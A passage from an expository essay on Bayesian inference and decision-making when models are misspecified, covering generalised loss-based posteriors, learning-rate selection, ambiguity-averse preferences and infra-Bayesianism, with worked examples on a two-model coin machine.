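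But they give different answers once data arrive. If the analyst conditions her uniform belief on 7 heads in 10 presses, and then asks which chance the machine would have in the nearest world where the family is true, the answer is 0.7 with probability 0.887. If she first supposes that the family is true, and then treats the ten results as the output of the supposed machine, that probability is 0.967. The first order treats the results as evidence about the real machine, which produced them, while the second gives the working posterior.

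It is also unclear why actual choices should follow probabilities based on a false supposition. A ticket that pays out if the next press gives heads remains valid whether or not the family is true. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 presses, the ticket is worth 70 pence if we suppose the family is true, while the analyst with a uniform belief would pay 50 or 51 pence.

Sprenger argues that choices should not follow these probabilities directly. He compares the statistician to an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball from gravity alone. Because air resistance and the shape of the ball also affect the path, the engineer corrects the result with experience and judgement. A Bayesian model likewise shows "our hypothetical degrees of belief under reasonable idealizing assumptions". How far to rely on it depends on how well it captures the relevant causes. Sprenger doesn't offer a general method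 for drawing conclusions about reality from a model, and notes that people who use non-Bayesian models lack one too.

This is a believable account of how careful people use models, but it means that Savage's axioms apply to the corrected opinion, since that is the one that guides action. After 7 heads in 10 presses, the model's price for the next head is about 69 pence and the analyst's own is 67, so she hardly needs to correct it. After 5,050 heads in 10,000, she has to take off almost 20 pence. The posterior does not show that the correction has grown. If anything, it looks more trustworthy, since it now puts nearly all its probability on one model.

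### Opinions about observations only

De Finetti would have rejected the question because, as Sprenger reports, he held that a probability given some hypothesis has meaning only if one could verify the hypothesis. If only observations have probabilities, nobody assigns one to a model, and a family of models with a prior is just a way to set betting prices on future results.

Part of Walker's defence, in De Blasi's account, starts with the statistician's series of guesses about where the next observation will come from. If the order of the data doesn't affect the guesses and they fit together properly, de Finetti's theorem splits them into a likelihood and a prior, and Bayes' rule is the right way to update them. This holds no matter how the data really arise. De Blasi finds the view interesting but notes that if the statistician instead chooses the family of models as an approximation to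 the truth, the parameter no longer stands for a long-run feature of the observations, and the prior needs another meaning. For that meaning, Walker turns to the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth.

The two halves of the defence are hard to reconcile. If the guesses are the analyst's real prices, Savage's argument covers the update, but she doesn't need the idea of closeness. If the prior is her opinion about closeness and the likelihood comes from a family she doesn't believe, there is no reason to expect the resulting guesses to be hers. If her belief is uniform, for example, she gives each of the two models a probability of one half of being the closer one. Updating within the family then gives a price of 58 pence for a second head after a first, while her own price is 67.

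Brown and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian priors from loss matching*, propose building a prior for the closest value from beliefs about a single observation. This requires little of the statistician, but for the machine, beliefs about a single press fix only the price of 50 pence. The family and the uniform belief already give that same price, and they differ in how much to learn from the result.

In 2023 Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker published a method called martingale posteriors, which takes the view about observations further. They reason that an analyst who had seen every press, past and future, would know the long-run frequency of heads. Her uncertainty about that frequency is therefore uncertainty about the presses she hasn't seen, and she can represent it by filling in their results.

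Suppose she has seen 7 heads and 3 tails, and her rule for pricing the next head is (heads + 1)/(presses + 2), which the uniform belief implies. She simulates an eleventh press with a probability of heads of 8/12. If it comes up heads, she uses 9/13 for the twelfth, and otherwise 8/13. She continues this way for a very long time, records the final proportion of heads, then starts again from the tenth press. In 88.7 per cent of such simulations the proportion ends above one half. She gets the same probability by conditioning, but the simulation gives it without her assigning a probability to a model or using a likelihood from the family.

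A pricing rule is a "martingale" if the price she expects to set after the next press equals her present price. Here the expected price is (8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 8/12, her present price. This condition makes the simulated prices settle down, and it is weaker than requiring the order of the data to be irrelevant. She can ask about any feature of the completed sequence, including which of two false models comes closer to it. If she put the family's prices into the simulation, 96.7 per cent of the runs would settle at 0.7 and the rest at 0.3, but these results would not represent her beliefs if she would refuse those prices.

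If the rule gives her real prices, Savage's theorem and the two conditions on later preferences support what she does with it, because a rule for pricing each press after every possible record amounts to a single probability over whole sequences. Such a rule can be written in one line when there are two outcomes, but few people have firm prices for the next observation in a regression with 50 covariates. De Blasi remarks that in practice statisticians derive their predictions from a model and a prior, not the other way round.

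One convenient rule takes the prices from the data. In its simplest form, the analyst prices the next head at the proportion of heads so far and continues in the same way with the simulated results. After 7 heads in 10 presses, this gives a probability of 0.91 that heads will make up more than half in the long run, which is close to 0.887. But she can't have followed this rule from the start, because it gives no price before the first press, and after a single head it prices the next one at a full pound, which means a tail has probability zero. If she adopts it after ten presses, she is in the same position as the statistician who picks a prior after looking at the results. Savage's argument can support her updates from the eleventh press onward, but the prices she starts from need some other defence.

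## Updating through a loss function instead of a true likelihood

Filling in future presses by simulation requires a price for each of them, and conditioning on which model is closer requires a belief about the real chance. An analyst may have neither. Bissiri and colleagues ask her only for a prior and a loss function l(θ, x), which measures how badly a value θ suits an observation x. Her target is the value of θ with the smallest average loss under the data-generating process F₀, which is the value that minimizes

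L(θ) = ∫ l(θ, x) dF₀(x)

If the loss is |θ − x|, the target is the population median, which exists whether or not anyone has a correct model of the population. In one application, Bissiri and colleagues look for genetic markers linked to survival in data from 918 colon cancer patients. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a full model of how the underlying risk changes over time, even though that isn't what they want to learn. They instead use a loss that depends only on the order of events, so they don't have to model the underlying risk.

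The choice of loss can change the target. For the machine with a real chance of heads of 0.1 and candidate values of 0.001 and 0.3, the logarithmic loss −log f(x; θ) selects 0.3, while the squared loss (x − θ)², with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, selects 0.001.

### Loss plus divergence

Bissiri and colleagues treat the posterior as something to choose. Let ν be any set of weights on the values of θ, and π the prior. The cost of choosing ν after seeing x is

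C(ν) = Σ ν(θ) l(θ, x) + Σ ν(θ) log( ν(θ) / π(θ) )

The first sum is the expected loss on the data, which is lower when ν puts more weight on values that fit well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ν from the prior, which penalizes large departures from the prior.

The minimum takes two lines to find. Let Z = Σ π(θ) exp(−l(θ, x)), and let ν*(θ) = π(θ) exp(−l(θ, x)) / Z. Combining the two sums gives

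C(ν) = KL(ν, ν*) − log Z

The divergence is smallest when ν equals ν*, so the best choice is ν*. This generalised posterior is the prior multiplied by the exponential of minus the loss and rescaled to add up to one.

If the loss is −log f(x; θ), then exp(−l) is the likelihood and ν* is the posterior from Bayes' rule. No step assumed that the family contains F₀. For the family with chances of 0.3 and 0.7, after 7 heads and 3 tails, the costs are:

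| Weight on 0.7 | Expected loss | Divergence from the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.80 | 0 | 7.80 |
| 0.887 | 6.49 | 0.34 | 6.83 |
| 0.967 | 6.22 | 0.55 | 6.77 |
| 1 | 6.11 | 0.69 | 6.80 |

The minimum is at 0.967, which is the working posterior. Jewson calls this the clearest account of what a Bayesian analysis with a misspecified model means, but adds that the posterior is valid in this sense only if one accepts the cost function as a good measure of how suitable a set of beliefs is.

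### Why this penalty and this measure of fit?

The argument for the Kullback–Leibler penalty is that an analyst who updates on x₁, then uses the result as her prior for x₂, should end with the same weights as if she had updated on both at once. The generalised posterior meets this requirement because it multiplies the prior by exp(−l₁) and then by exp(−l₂). Bissiri and colleagues prove that among g-divergences, which average some function of the ratio ν(θ)/π(θ), only the Kullback–Leibler divergence meets it.

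The restriction to that class matters. Suppose the penalty is instead the sum over θ of ν/π − log(ν/π) − 1, without weighting the terms by the prior. Setting the slope of the total cost to zero gives

1/ν(θ) = 1/π(θ) + l(θ, x) + constant

Losses also add up under this rule, so updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. This property therefore doesn't single out the Kullback–Leibler divergence among all possible penalties.

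Bissiri and colleagues give another derivation that uses an extra condition instead of penalties. The condition is that an analyst who discards some values of θ gets the same result whether she discards them before or after updating. The rule with 1/ν fails this condition.

Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, give a full proof along these lines for finite sets. Adding a constant to every loss has no effect, so the new odds between two values can depend only on their old odds and on d, the difference between their losses. With three values, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third, both before and after the update, so the new odds must equal the old odds times some factor r(d). Updating in two steps requires r(d₁ + d₂) = r(d₁)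 r(d₂), and a larger loss must lower the odds, so r(d) must be exp(−λd) for some positive number λ.

The measure of fit is also open to question. Bissiri and colleagues say it must be the expected loss, since ν represents beliefs. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) uses −log Σ ν(θ) f(x; θ), which scores the averaged prediction instead of averaging the separate models' scores. The penalty is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior weights, which are lower for models likely to do worse on new data than on old.

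Those prior weights are equal for two fixed candidates, which have no parameters to fit. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 presses, Vassend's criterion gives the 0.7 model a weight of about 0.51, because the mixture then gives heads a probability of 0.505, matching the observed frequency. The generalised posterior with logarithmic loss gives odds of 10³⁷ to 1 in favour of the 0.7 model. Vassend's weights are better for predicting this machine, but they fail the test of updating in two steps. Starting from equal weights, updating on a head and a tail together leaves the weight at 0.50, but updating on the head and then the tail moves it to 0.48. This failure may matter less because Vassend reads the weights as degrees of trust in each model's predictions, not as beliefs that a model is true.

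### Must there be an update?

Both derivations assume that a correct update exists and depends only on the loss and the prior. In the preprint, Bissiri and colleagues defend this assumption by writing that "updating beliefs is mandatory". They think that because the analyst has a well-defined target, an opinion about where it lies and new information about it, some function must turn the old opinion into a new one.

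This premise excludes ordinary conditioning for some coherent people. Suppose the analyst's real belief about the chance of heads is uniform, and her target is whichever of 0.3 and 0.7 has the smaller average loss. Her conditional probability that the target is 0.7 is 0.887 after 7 heads in 10 presses, but only 0.52 after 5,002 heads in 10,000. Her prior and the difference between the two losses are the same in both cases, so any rule that depends only on the loss and the prior must give the same answer both times. Savage's argument supports her updating by conditioning, but the premise rules it out.

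When Bissiri and colleagues call their posteriors the only coherent ones under misspecification, "coherent" must therefore mean satisfying their own conditions. Their rule is meant for someone with no probabilities for the data, but it is unclear why such a person must have an updated probability at all. She has no earlier preferences about what to do after seven heads, so there are none for dynamic consistency to preserve, and she might reasonably decline to state a single new probability.

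In an example from Bissiri and Walker, a bookmaker has set probabilities for six horses in a race when it starts to rain. Updating them by Bayes' rule would require the probability of rain given that each horse wins, and Bissiri and Walker regard it as hopeless to specify such probabilities for everything that might happen before a race. They recommend that the bookmaker instead assign each horse a loss based on the rain, with higher losses for horses that run badly in the wet.

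This formula gives the bookmaker hardly any guidance. For any new probabilities q that leave no horse impossible, the loss −log(q/p), with λ set to 1, turns the old probabilities p into exactly q. Someone who chooses the loss after hearing the news can therefore use the rule to justify any such revision. The rule constrains revisions only if the analyst fixes the loss in advance and applies it to each observation, as she does with the machine.

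### The learning rate

The proof doesn't determine λ because a loss has no natural scale. Doubling every loss doesn't change which value of θ is best, but it squares every factor by which the data change the odds. Statisticians call λ the learning rate, and also write it as w or η. When λ is zero, the posterior equals the prior, and as λ grows, the posterior concentrates on the value of θ with the smallest loss on the data.

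For example, under squared loss, the loss from a head is 0.09 if θ is 0.7 and 0.49 if θ is 0.3, and these values are swapped for a tail. After 7 heads and 3 tails, a learning rate of 1 gives θ = 0.7 a probability of 0.83. A rate of one half gives it 0.69, and a rate of about 2.12 gives it 0.967, the same as Bayes' rule. The target and the data are the same at all three rates.

Bissiri and colleagues regard the learning rate as settled at 1 for logarithmic loss, even when the model family is false, but their conditions don't imply this. Someone who believes the family has a reason to use 1, because the likelihood then contains her own probabilities. If nobody believes it, a rate of one half satisfies the same conditions. As Jewson notes, the literature on learning rates generally doesn't distinguish between a false likelihood and another kind of loss.

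A learning rate below 1 is also a bad plan for someone who does believe the family. If she uses a rate of one half, then after a head she will price a bet on a second head at about 54 pence, as the cautious colleague does, so the same bookmaker could profit from her.

### Ways to set it

One common approach is to match the width of the posterior to how much the estimate really varies from one data set to another. In the single-parameter version of the sandwich formula, a learning rate of w changes the posterior's variance from 1/(nA) to 1/(nwA). This agrees with the estimate's real variance, B/(nA²), if

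w = A/B

For the faulty machine that repeats every odd-numbered result, A is 8 and B is 16, so w is one half. This is sensible because the analyst had counted every result twice. Her 95 per cent intervals now contain the long-run frequency about 95 per cent of the time. Simon Lyddon, Holmes and Walker estimate the learning rate w by comparison with a version of the bootstrap, a method that measures variability by reweighting or resampling the data. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) offers a new way to match the variance. But Jewson points out that when there are several parameters, a single learning rate generally can't give all of them the right spread.

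Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin adjust the learning rate until the intervals cover the target as often as they should in resampled data. This requires repeating the analysis many times for each candidate rate, which *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) describes as computationally demanding even in simple applications.

Holmes and Walker proposed a different match in 2017, which *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains. They measure how much information the analyst gains in moving from the prior to the posterior. Then they choose the rate so that the expected gain from the real process equals the gain Bayes' rule would give if the closest model were true. With their measure, a rate of η multiplies the gain by η², so

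η = √( expected gain if the closest model is true / expected gain under the real process )

If real data would move the posterior further than expected under the model, the rate falls below 1. The real process is unknown, so in practice one has to use the observed data to estimate how far real data would move the posterior.

Other methods rely on judgement. For instance, Bissiri and colleagues suggest that the analyst say how many observations her prior is worth. In an analysis of how sixteen states in the American South voted between 1900 and 1968, they set the rate by asking how strongly a given improvement in fit should change one's beliefs. They got 0.0036 or 0.0012, depending on how demanding they made the benchmark, and they call the rate quite stable. But with equal prior weights, posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 at the higher rate become 10 to 1 at the lower.

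### SafeBayes

Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes method sets the learning rate by how well the posterior predicts. Grünwald and van Ommen tested it on the regressions where ordinary updating went wrong. In its basic version, the analyst goes through the data in order with each candidate rate. Before every observation, she computes the generalised posterior from the earlier observations. She then records the average logarithmic penalty that single values of θ drawn from that posterior would incur on the new observation. She chooses the rate with the smallest total penalty.

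She averages the penalties rather than the predictions, and the difference matters. If she gives 0.3 and 0.7 equal weight, the averaged prediction for the next press is 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens. Drawing one of the two values at random gives an expected penalty of 0.78. In the regressions, the averaged prediction scored well, which hid how much the models disagreed. SafeBayes penalizes this disagreement, so it chooses a rate far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior remains spread over models that predict differently. In one example with 100 observations, it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well.

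A Bayesian might prefer to put a prior on the learning rate and update it along with everything else. Grünwald and van Ommen tried a version of this and found that it did not penalize complicated models nearly enough. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) returns to inferring the rate. Grünwald and van Ommen also propose four versions of SafeBayes, and found one uncompetitive and no clear winner among the other three.

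SafeBayes doesn't help with the fair machine, because it is designed to find the best member of a family and here neither member is better. Both 0.3 and 0.7 have an expected penalty of 0.78 on every press, so the expected total penalty is the same for every learning rate. But the rate still has a large effect on the posterior. After 10,000 presses, the analyst would typically need a rate of around 0.01 to keep her odds moderate.

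No method for choosing the learning rate is generally accepted. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) reports that in a comparison by Wu and Martin, no method handled severe misspecification in every case, although Syring and Martin's tended to give good coverage. Comparing simulated data with real data, as Gelman and Shalizi do, might also help in choosing the rate. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) finds an exact degeneracy in models based on bell curves, which limits what such a check can show about the rate.

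Some researchers set the rate to 1. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) does so partly because choosing a rate is known to be difficult. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, do so to isolate the effect of their scoring rule, which gives less influence to observations that are very improbable under a model.

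However, a rate of 1 gives updates of different strengths under different losses. With one member of Choi and colleagues' family of scores (β = 2), each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by about 1.5, compared with 2.3 under logarithmic loss. Jewson warns that the framework lets the analyst choose almost any loss but doesn't guarantee that the resulting uncertainty means anything.

### When a generalised posterior is a Bayesian one

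McAlinn and Takanashi ask when a generalised posterior could also have come from Bayes' rule with the same prior. By their theorem, this is so for every possible x exactly when there is a likelihood p(x; θ) such that

l(θ, x) = −(1/η) log p(x; θ) + c(x)

where c(x) may depend on the data but not on θ. The proof is short. If two posteriors with the same prior always agree, then exp(−ηl) and the likelihood can differ only by a factor that doesn't involve θ. Taking logarithms gives the formula. In the other direction, such a factor cancels when the analyst rescales her weights to add up to one.

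The theorem can be used to test whether updating through a loss function is Bayesian. Let A(θ) be the sum of exp(−ηl(θ, x)) over all possible observations x, or the integral if the observations are continuous. If A(θ) is finite and the same for every θ, dividing exp(−ηl(θ, x)) by it gives a genuine likelihood, so the update is Bayesian. The absolute loss |θ − x| passes this test if x can be any real number, and it corresponds to a distribution with a sharp peak at θ and exponential tails on both sides.

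McAlinn and Takanashi also state the converse, that every Bayesian update passes the test, but this is too strong because their theorem allows a factor that depends only on the data. Suppose the analyst uses logarithmic loss for the family of two but subtracts log 2 from the loss whenever the result is heads. Her posterior doesn't change, so it is still exactly Bayesian, but A(θ) is now 1 + θ, which is 1.7 for one member and 1.3 for the other. The correct test is whether *some* factor depending only on the data would make all the totals equal to one.

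Their example of a loss that isn't Bayesian still holds after the correction. An analyst estimates the spread σ of measurements centred on zero using the loss Σ y²/(2σ²). The log likelihood of a bell curve has an extra term, n log σ, which penalizes large spreads. Without it, exp(−ηy²/(2σ²)) increases with σ for every nonzero measurement. A larger σ therefore always has a larger total, so no factor that depends only on the data can make the totals equal.

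Suppose σ is either 1 or 2, she gives each value a probability of one half, and the learning rate is 1. Any measurement other than zero raises her probability for 2. Even a measurement of 0.1 does this, although under a bell curve it is almost twice as probable if σ is 1. If she treats the posterior as her beliefs, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on σ = 2 from her for 50 pence before the measurement and sell it back to her for more after any nonzero measurement.

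This is an unusually bad loss function for learning about spread, since its average is smallest when σ is infinite. But the analyst faces a sure loss even though the update meets the requirement that two batches of data give the same answer as one. That requirement concerns two ways of processing the same data, whereas dynamic consistency concerns whether a person's later choices match her earlier plans. McAlinn and Takanashi make the same distinction and say that loss-based updating replaces dynamic consistency instead of preserving it.

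The free term c(x) also affects comparisons between models. A Bayesian compares two models by the probabilities they assigned to the data, which are the normalizing constants of their posteriors. Subtracting log 2 from the loss for each head leaves the analyst's posterior unchanged but makes her constant 128 times larger after seven heads. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that, outside the Bayesian case, ratios of these constants aren't evidence for one model over another unless something else fixes the scale and the free term. They recommend comparing the models' predictions on new data by a proper score.

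### Beliefs or randomized choices?

When a loss-based posterior isn't Bayesian, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret it as a randomized decision rule. Its weights are the probabilities with which the analyst would pick each θ as her action, and the prior is a default rule she is reluctant to depart from. They call this a decision posterior, in contrast to a belief posterior, which gives conditional probabilities derived from preferences between acts, as Savage described.

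But she has no reason to randomize if she maximizes expected utility. Suppose her preferences between randomized rules satisfy the usual axioms for lotteries, including independence, which means that mixing two rules with the same third rule never reverses her preference between them. The value of a rule is then the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best rule puts all its weight on the best action. If several actions tie for best, randomizing among them is no better or worse than choosing one.

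In the table of costs, the expected loss after 7 heads and 3 tails is 6.22 with a weight of 0.967 on 0.7, and 6.11 with a weight of 1. Without the divergence penalty, she would put all the weight on 0.7. Bissiri and colleagues call one set of beliefs better than another if it has a lower expected loss under the data-generating process. By that standard alone, the best beliefs would also be certain.

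A strictly proper score gives a person a reason to report exactly the uncertainty she has. But the expected loss in Bissiri and colleagues' formula is a plain average over the weights, so it doesn't reward spreading them out.

McAlinn and Takanashi therefore assume preferences that trade expected loss against a penalty for departing from the default. They require that independent problems can be solved separately, which makes the penalty for a joint departure equal the sum of the separate penalties. From this they conclude that the penalty must be the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That doesn't follow from this requirement alone, because the divergence with its arguments swapped also adds up across independent problems. Their other requirement, that updating in two steps should equal updating in one, rules out the swapped version, so the conclusion still holds. They state explicitly that they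 assume the trade-off between loss and penalty rather than derive it.

This makes it hard to regard loss-based updating as an extension of Savage's justification. A posterior that spreads its weight over unequal actions requires preferences that violate independence, the counterpart for lotteries of Savage's P2. The premises about the learning rate and the default rule have no counterpart among P1 to P7. Loss-based updating has a separate justification, which appeals to someone who accepts the cost function, or who wants intervals with good coverage or estimates that a few extreme observations can't distort. Ordinary updating with a false model may serve these reasonable aims badly.

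Even a posterior that passes the corrected test may not express anyone's beliefs. With squared loss and a learning rate of 1, the analyst's weights on the family of two are exactly those of a Bayesian who is certain that the chance of heads is either about 0.40 or about 0.60, chances the analyst never considered. For a family of two and a machine with two outcomes, a rule is Bayesian for some pair of chances whenever each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by a fixed number above 1 and each tail multiplies them by a fixed number below 1. Savage's argument would support her weights if she would bet at the prices those chances imply, but we can't tell from the algebra whether she would.

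## Choosing when every model is feared to be wrong

While the loss-based methods change how an analyst weighs her models, another approach keeps the same models and changes how she chooses between acts. She takes the models seriously but fears that none of them is correct, so she favours acts that would still do reasonably well if the data-generating process were only close to one of them. Economists call this attitude misspecification concern. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (final version 2025), Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci derive a decision rule for it from axioms, without Wald's assumption that the correct model is in the set.

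Misspecification concern depends on what the agent thinks of her models, whether or not they are in fact wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes this concern in terms of what the agent expects to learn. An agent who trusts her set of models expects that enough evidence would concentrate her beliefs on one of them, while an agent with misspecification concern does not commit to that expectation.

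### A penalty for distance

The four economists call a model structured if the decision-maker has a substantive reason to propose it, as with a climate model built on physics. All other distributions are unstructured. She has no reason to believe any of those in particular, and uses them only to check how an act would fare if her structured models were wrong. Let Q be the set of structured models and p any distribution at all. She ranks acts by

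V(f) = min over all p of { ∫ u(f) dp + C(p) }, where C(p) = min over q in Q of c(p, q)

The integral is the expected utility of the act if p is correct. C(p) is a penalty for the distance between p and the nearest structured model, and it is zero only if p is structured. The minimum is therefore reached at a distribution that is bad for the act but not too far from the structured models. A remote distribution may be disastrous for the act, but its large penalty keeps it from attaining the minimum.

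If the penalty is infinite outside Q, the formula gives the lowest expected utility among the structured models. This is the max-min rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. Someone who follows it is cautious because she doesn't know which of her models is right, but she acts as though one of them must be. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. If the penalty outside Q is finite, she also guards against the possibility that all her models are wrong.

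In the entropic form, the penalty is a positive number λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q). The formula then simplifies to

V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ log ∫ exp(−u(f)/λ) dq

A smaller λ puts a lower penalty on departures from the models, so it represents a greater fear that they are wrong. If Q contains a single model, economists call these multiplier preferences. Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced them in 2001, drawing on the engineering theory of robust control.

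### Refusing a favourable bet

Suppose the analyst posits only the model with a 0.7 chance of heads, and λ is 1. A bet gains her 1 unit of utility if the next press gives heads and loses 1 unit if it gives tails. Its expected utility under the model is 0.4, but its cautious value is

−log(0.7e⁻¹ + 0.3e) = −log 1.073 ≈ −0.07

The distribution that produces the minimum gives heads a chance of 0.24. Under it the bet has an expected utility of −0.52, and the penalty adds 0.45, for a total of −0.07. Declining is worth 0, so she refuses the bet. She can find this distribution by multiplying the model's probability of each outcome by the exponential of minus that outcome's utility, then rescaling. A generalised posterior has the same form, with a loss in place of the utility.

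At λ = 2 the bet is worth 0.17 and she accepts it. She switches from refusing to accepting at a λ of about 1.18. The size of the stakes matters as much as λ does. At λ = 1, she would accept the same bet for half a unit, because its cautious value is 0.08. The form of the penalty also matters, though less in this case. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* discusses another penalty that, for bets like this one, subtracts the variance divided by 2λ from the mean. At λ = 1 the original bet is then worth 0.4 − 0.42, or −0.02, and she still refuses it.

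### Which axiom fails

The analyst does not break any of Savage's axioms by refusing a bet her own model favours. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) proves that preferences with one model and an entropic penalty satisfy the sure-thing principle. Ranking acts by −λ log ∫ exp(−u/λ) dq gives the same order as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−u/λ). In bets on the machine, she is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who gives heads a probability of 0.7 and is more risk-averse than u alone implies.

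An observer who saw only those bets could not tell whether the bettor feared a wrong model or disliked risk. The observer could tell if the bettor also gambled at known odds. If she drew from an urn in which she had counted seven winning balls out of ten, the same stakes would be worth 0.4 to her. Strzalecki shows that this pattern fits Ellsberg's urn experiments, in which most people prefer known odds to unknown ones.

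The sure-thing principle fails once she posits both 0.3 and 0.7. Recall the four one-pound tickets on the first two presses. Ticket f wins on two heads, and g wins on a head followed by a tail. Tickets f′ and g′ win in the same cases and also if the first press gives tails. If a pound is worth one unit of utility and λ is 1, their values are:

| Ticket | Chance of winning if θ = 0.3 | Chance of winning if θ = 0.7 | Cautious value |
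|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| g | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| f′ | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| g′ | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

She prefers g to f but f′ to g′, although the only change is a payment that both tickets in each pair share. That payment matters to her as a hedge. A machine that rarely gives two heads often gives tails first, so f′ has the same chance of winning under either model. The sure-thing principle rules out letting a shared payment change her preference, even when it works as a hedge.

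This reversal doesn't depend on misspecification concern, since the max-min rule also produces it. The concern shows up in a condition on lotteries. The four economists allow consequences to be lotteries with known chances and give the decision-maker two preference relations. Her mental preference covers the comparisons she could defend to others. It ranks one act above another only if that act has the higher cautious value under every structured model taken separately. Tickets f and g have no mental ranking, because f has the higher cautious value under one model and g under the other. Her behavioural preference governs what she does, and it must be complete because she eventually has to choose.

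Two axioms connect them. Consistency requires her to follow the mental preference wherever it gives a ranking. Caution requires her to take a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless the mental preference ranks the act at least as high. Caution makes her judge each act by the least favourable model. Without it, she could combine the models in other ways, for example by using a prior to average their cautious values.

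The axiom to give up is independence, the rule that mixing two acts with a third never reverses the preference between them. The four economists prove that if the mental preference satisfied independence, the formula would reduce to the max-min rule and she would trust her models fully. The same happens under a weaker version that covers only mixtures with a sure outcome. For example, she refuses the bet on heads. But if a separate fair coin toss decided whether the bet went ahead, her expected utility would be 0.5 if the bet's coin landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails, as with the half-unit bet, and she would accept. Even the weaker version of independence forbids this pair of choices.

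This is a good argument that anyone concerned about misspecification must give up independence, but it doesn't establish that a rational person should be concerned. The four economists support that second claim by appealing to the practice of scientists who treat models as approximations. A defender of Savage can accept everything they say about models and answer that someone whose model is approximate should spread her probability more widely, with no change to the axioms.

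*Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) separates the fear of a wrong model from the attitude to ambiguity. Suppose the analyst learned that 0.7 fits the machine better than her other model. If she believed that one of the two was exactly right, she would now value the bet on heads at 0.4. If she still values it at −0.07, she distrusts even her best model. Maselli shows that the strength of this distrust can be compared between two people without assuming anything about how they deal with ambiguity.

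### Choosing after the first press

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* avoids the question of updating by having its agent commit to a complete plan at the start. Suppose instead that the analyst chooses between her tickets after seeing the first press give heads. Choosing between f and g now means betting on either a second head or a tail, and so does choosing between f′ and g′. She must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires her to bet on tails in the first case and heads in the second, as she planned. Consequentialism requires her to make the same bet in both, because the cases differ only in what a first tail would have paid.

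Keeping consequentialism can be expensive. For simplicity, suppose she follows the max-min rule and updates each model separately. After a head, the worst chance of winning is 0.3 whether she bets on heads or tails, so an extra penny on the tails ticket is enough to make her choose it. Before the first press, she values the plan f′ at 79 pence, but if she foresees switching to tails after a head, she values what she will actually do at only 51 pence. She would therefore pay up to 28 pence to have someone take the later choice away from her.

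Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism by letting the updated preferences depend on the plan the agent had chosen and on the other plans that were available. In an earlier paper on the max-min rule, they have the agent apply Bayes' rule to only some of her models, selected so that her original plan remains the best. In the ticket example, after one head, the models and their mixtures put the chance of a second between 0.3 and 0.7. She keeps only chances of 0.5 or less if she had planned on g, and only chances of 0.5 or more if she had planned on f′.

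Their 2008 paper extends the method to many other kinds of caution. In one example, an urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them black and the rest red or yellow. The agent thinks it equally likely that 20 or 40 are red, then learns that a ball drawn from the urn is not yellow. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of 20 red balls to 0.417. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule changes it to 0.459 if she had planned to bet on black and 0.376 if she had planned to bet against it.

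The rule has the advantage of protecting these plans, which were optimal at the start. But 0.459 and 0.376 are hard to regard as opinions about the urn, because the evidence is the same in both cases. They seem to be weights that make her carry out her plan, and someone who wants to know what to believe about the urn can't learn that from them.

Fear that a model is wrong doesn't by itself require any departure from conditioning. When there is a single model and an entropic penalty, Hanany and Klibanoff find that the agent updates the model itself by Bayes' rule under a large class of dynamically consistent rules. This is what one would expect if multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle.

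### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory that also keeps dynamic consistency. They designed it for artificial agents that are too small to hold an exact description of the world around them, especially if that world contains other agents of the same kind. Since no single distribution such an agent can write down will be true, each hypothesis in the theory is a set of distributions. For example, a hypothesis might give odd-numbered presses a 0.7 chance of heads and put no constraint on even-numbered presses. The agent values an act by its lowest expected utility over the set.

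To update, the agent needs to remember what it would have received if the evidence had been different. Suppose it learns E, and its policy would have yielded g outside E. For each distribution in the set, it keeps two things:

- the part of the distribution that lies inside E, without rescaling it to add up to one;
- a constant, equal to the utility that the distribution expected from g outside E.

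Let V be the value before the update and fEg the act that gives f on E and g elsewhere. With utilities between 0 and 1, the new value of f is

[V(fEg) − V(0Eg)] / [V(1Eg) − V(0Eg)]

The subtraction and division only adjust the scale. The agent prefers f to h after learning E if and only if it preferred fEg to hEg beforehand, so it carries out its plan. Machina recommended this comparison.

To test this with the tickets, suppose the hypothesis is the set containing the two models and their mixtures, and the first press gives heads. If a first tail would have paid nothing, a ticket on heads at the second press is worth 0.09/0.3, or 30 pence, and one on tails is worth 70 pence. If a first tail would have paid a pound, the ticket on heads is worth (0.79 − 0.3)/0.7, or 70 pence, and the one on tails is worth 30 pence. The agent bets on tails in the first case and heads in the second, as it had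 planned.

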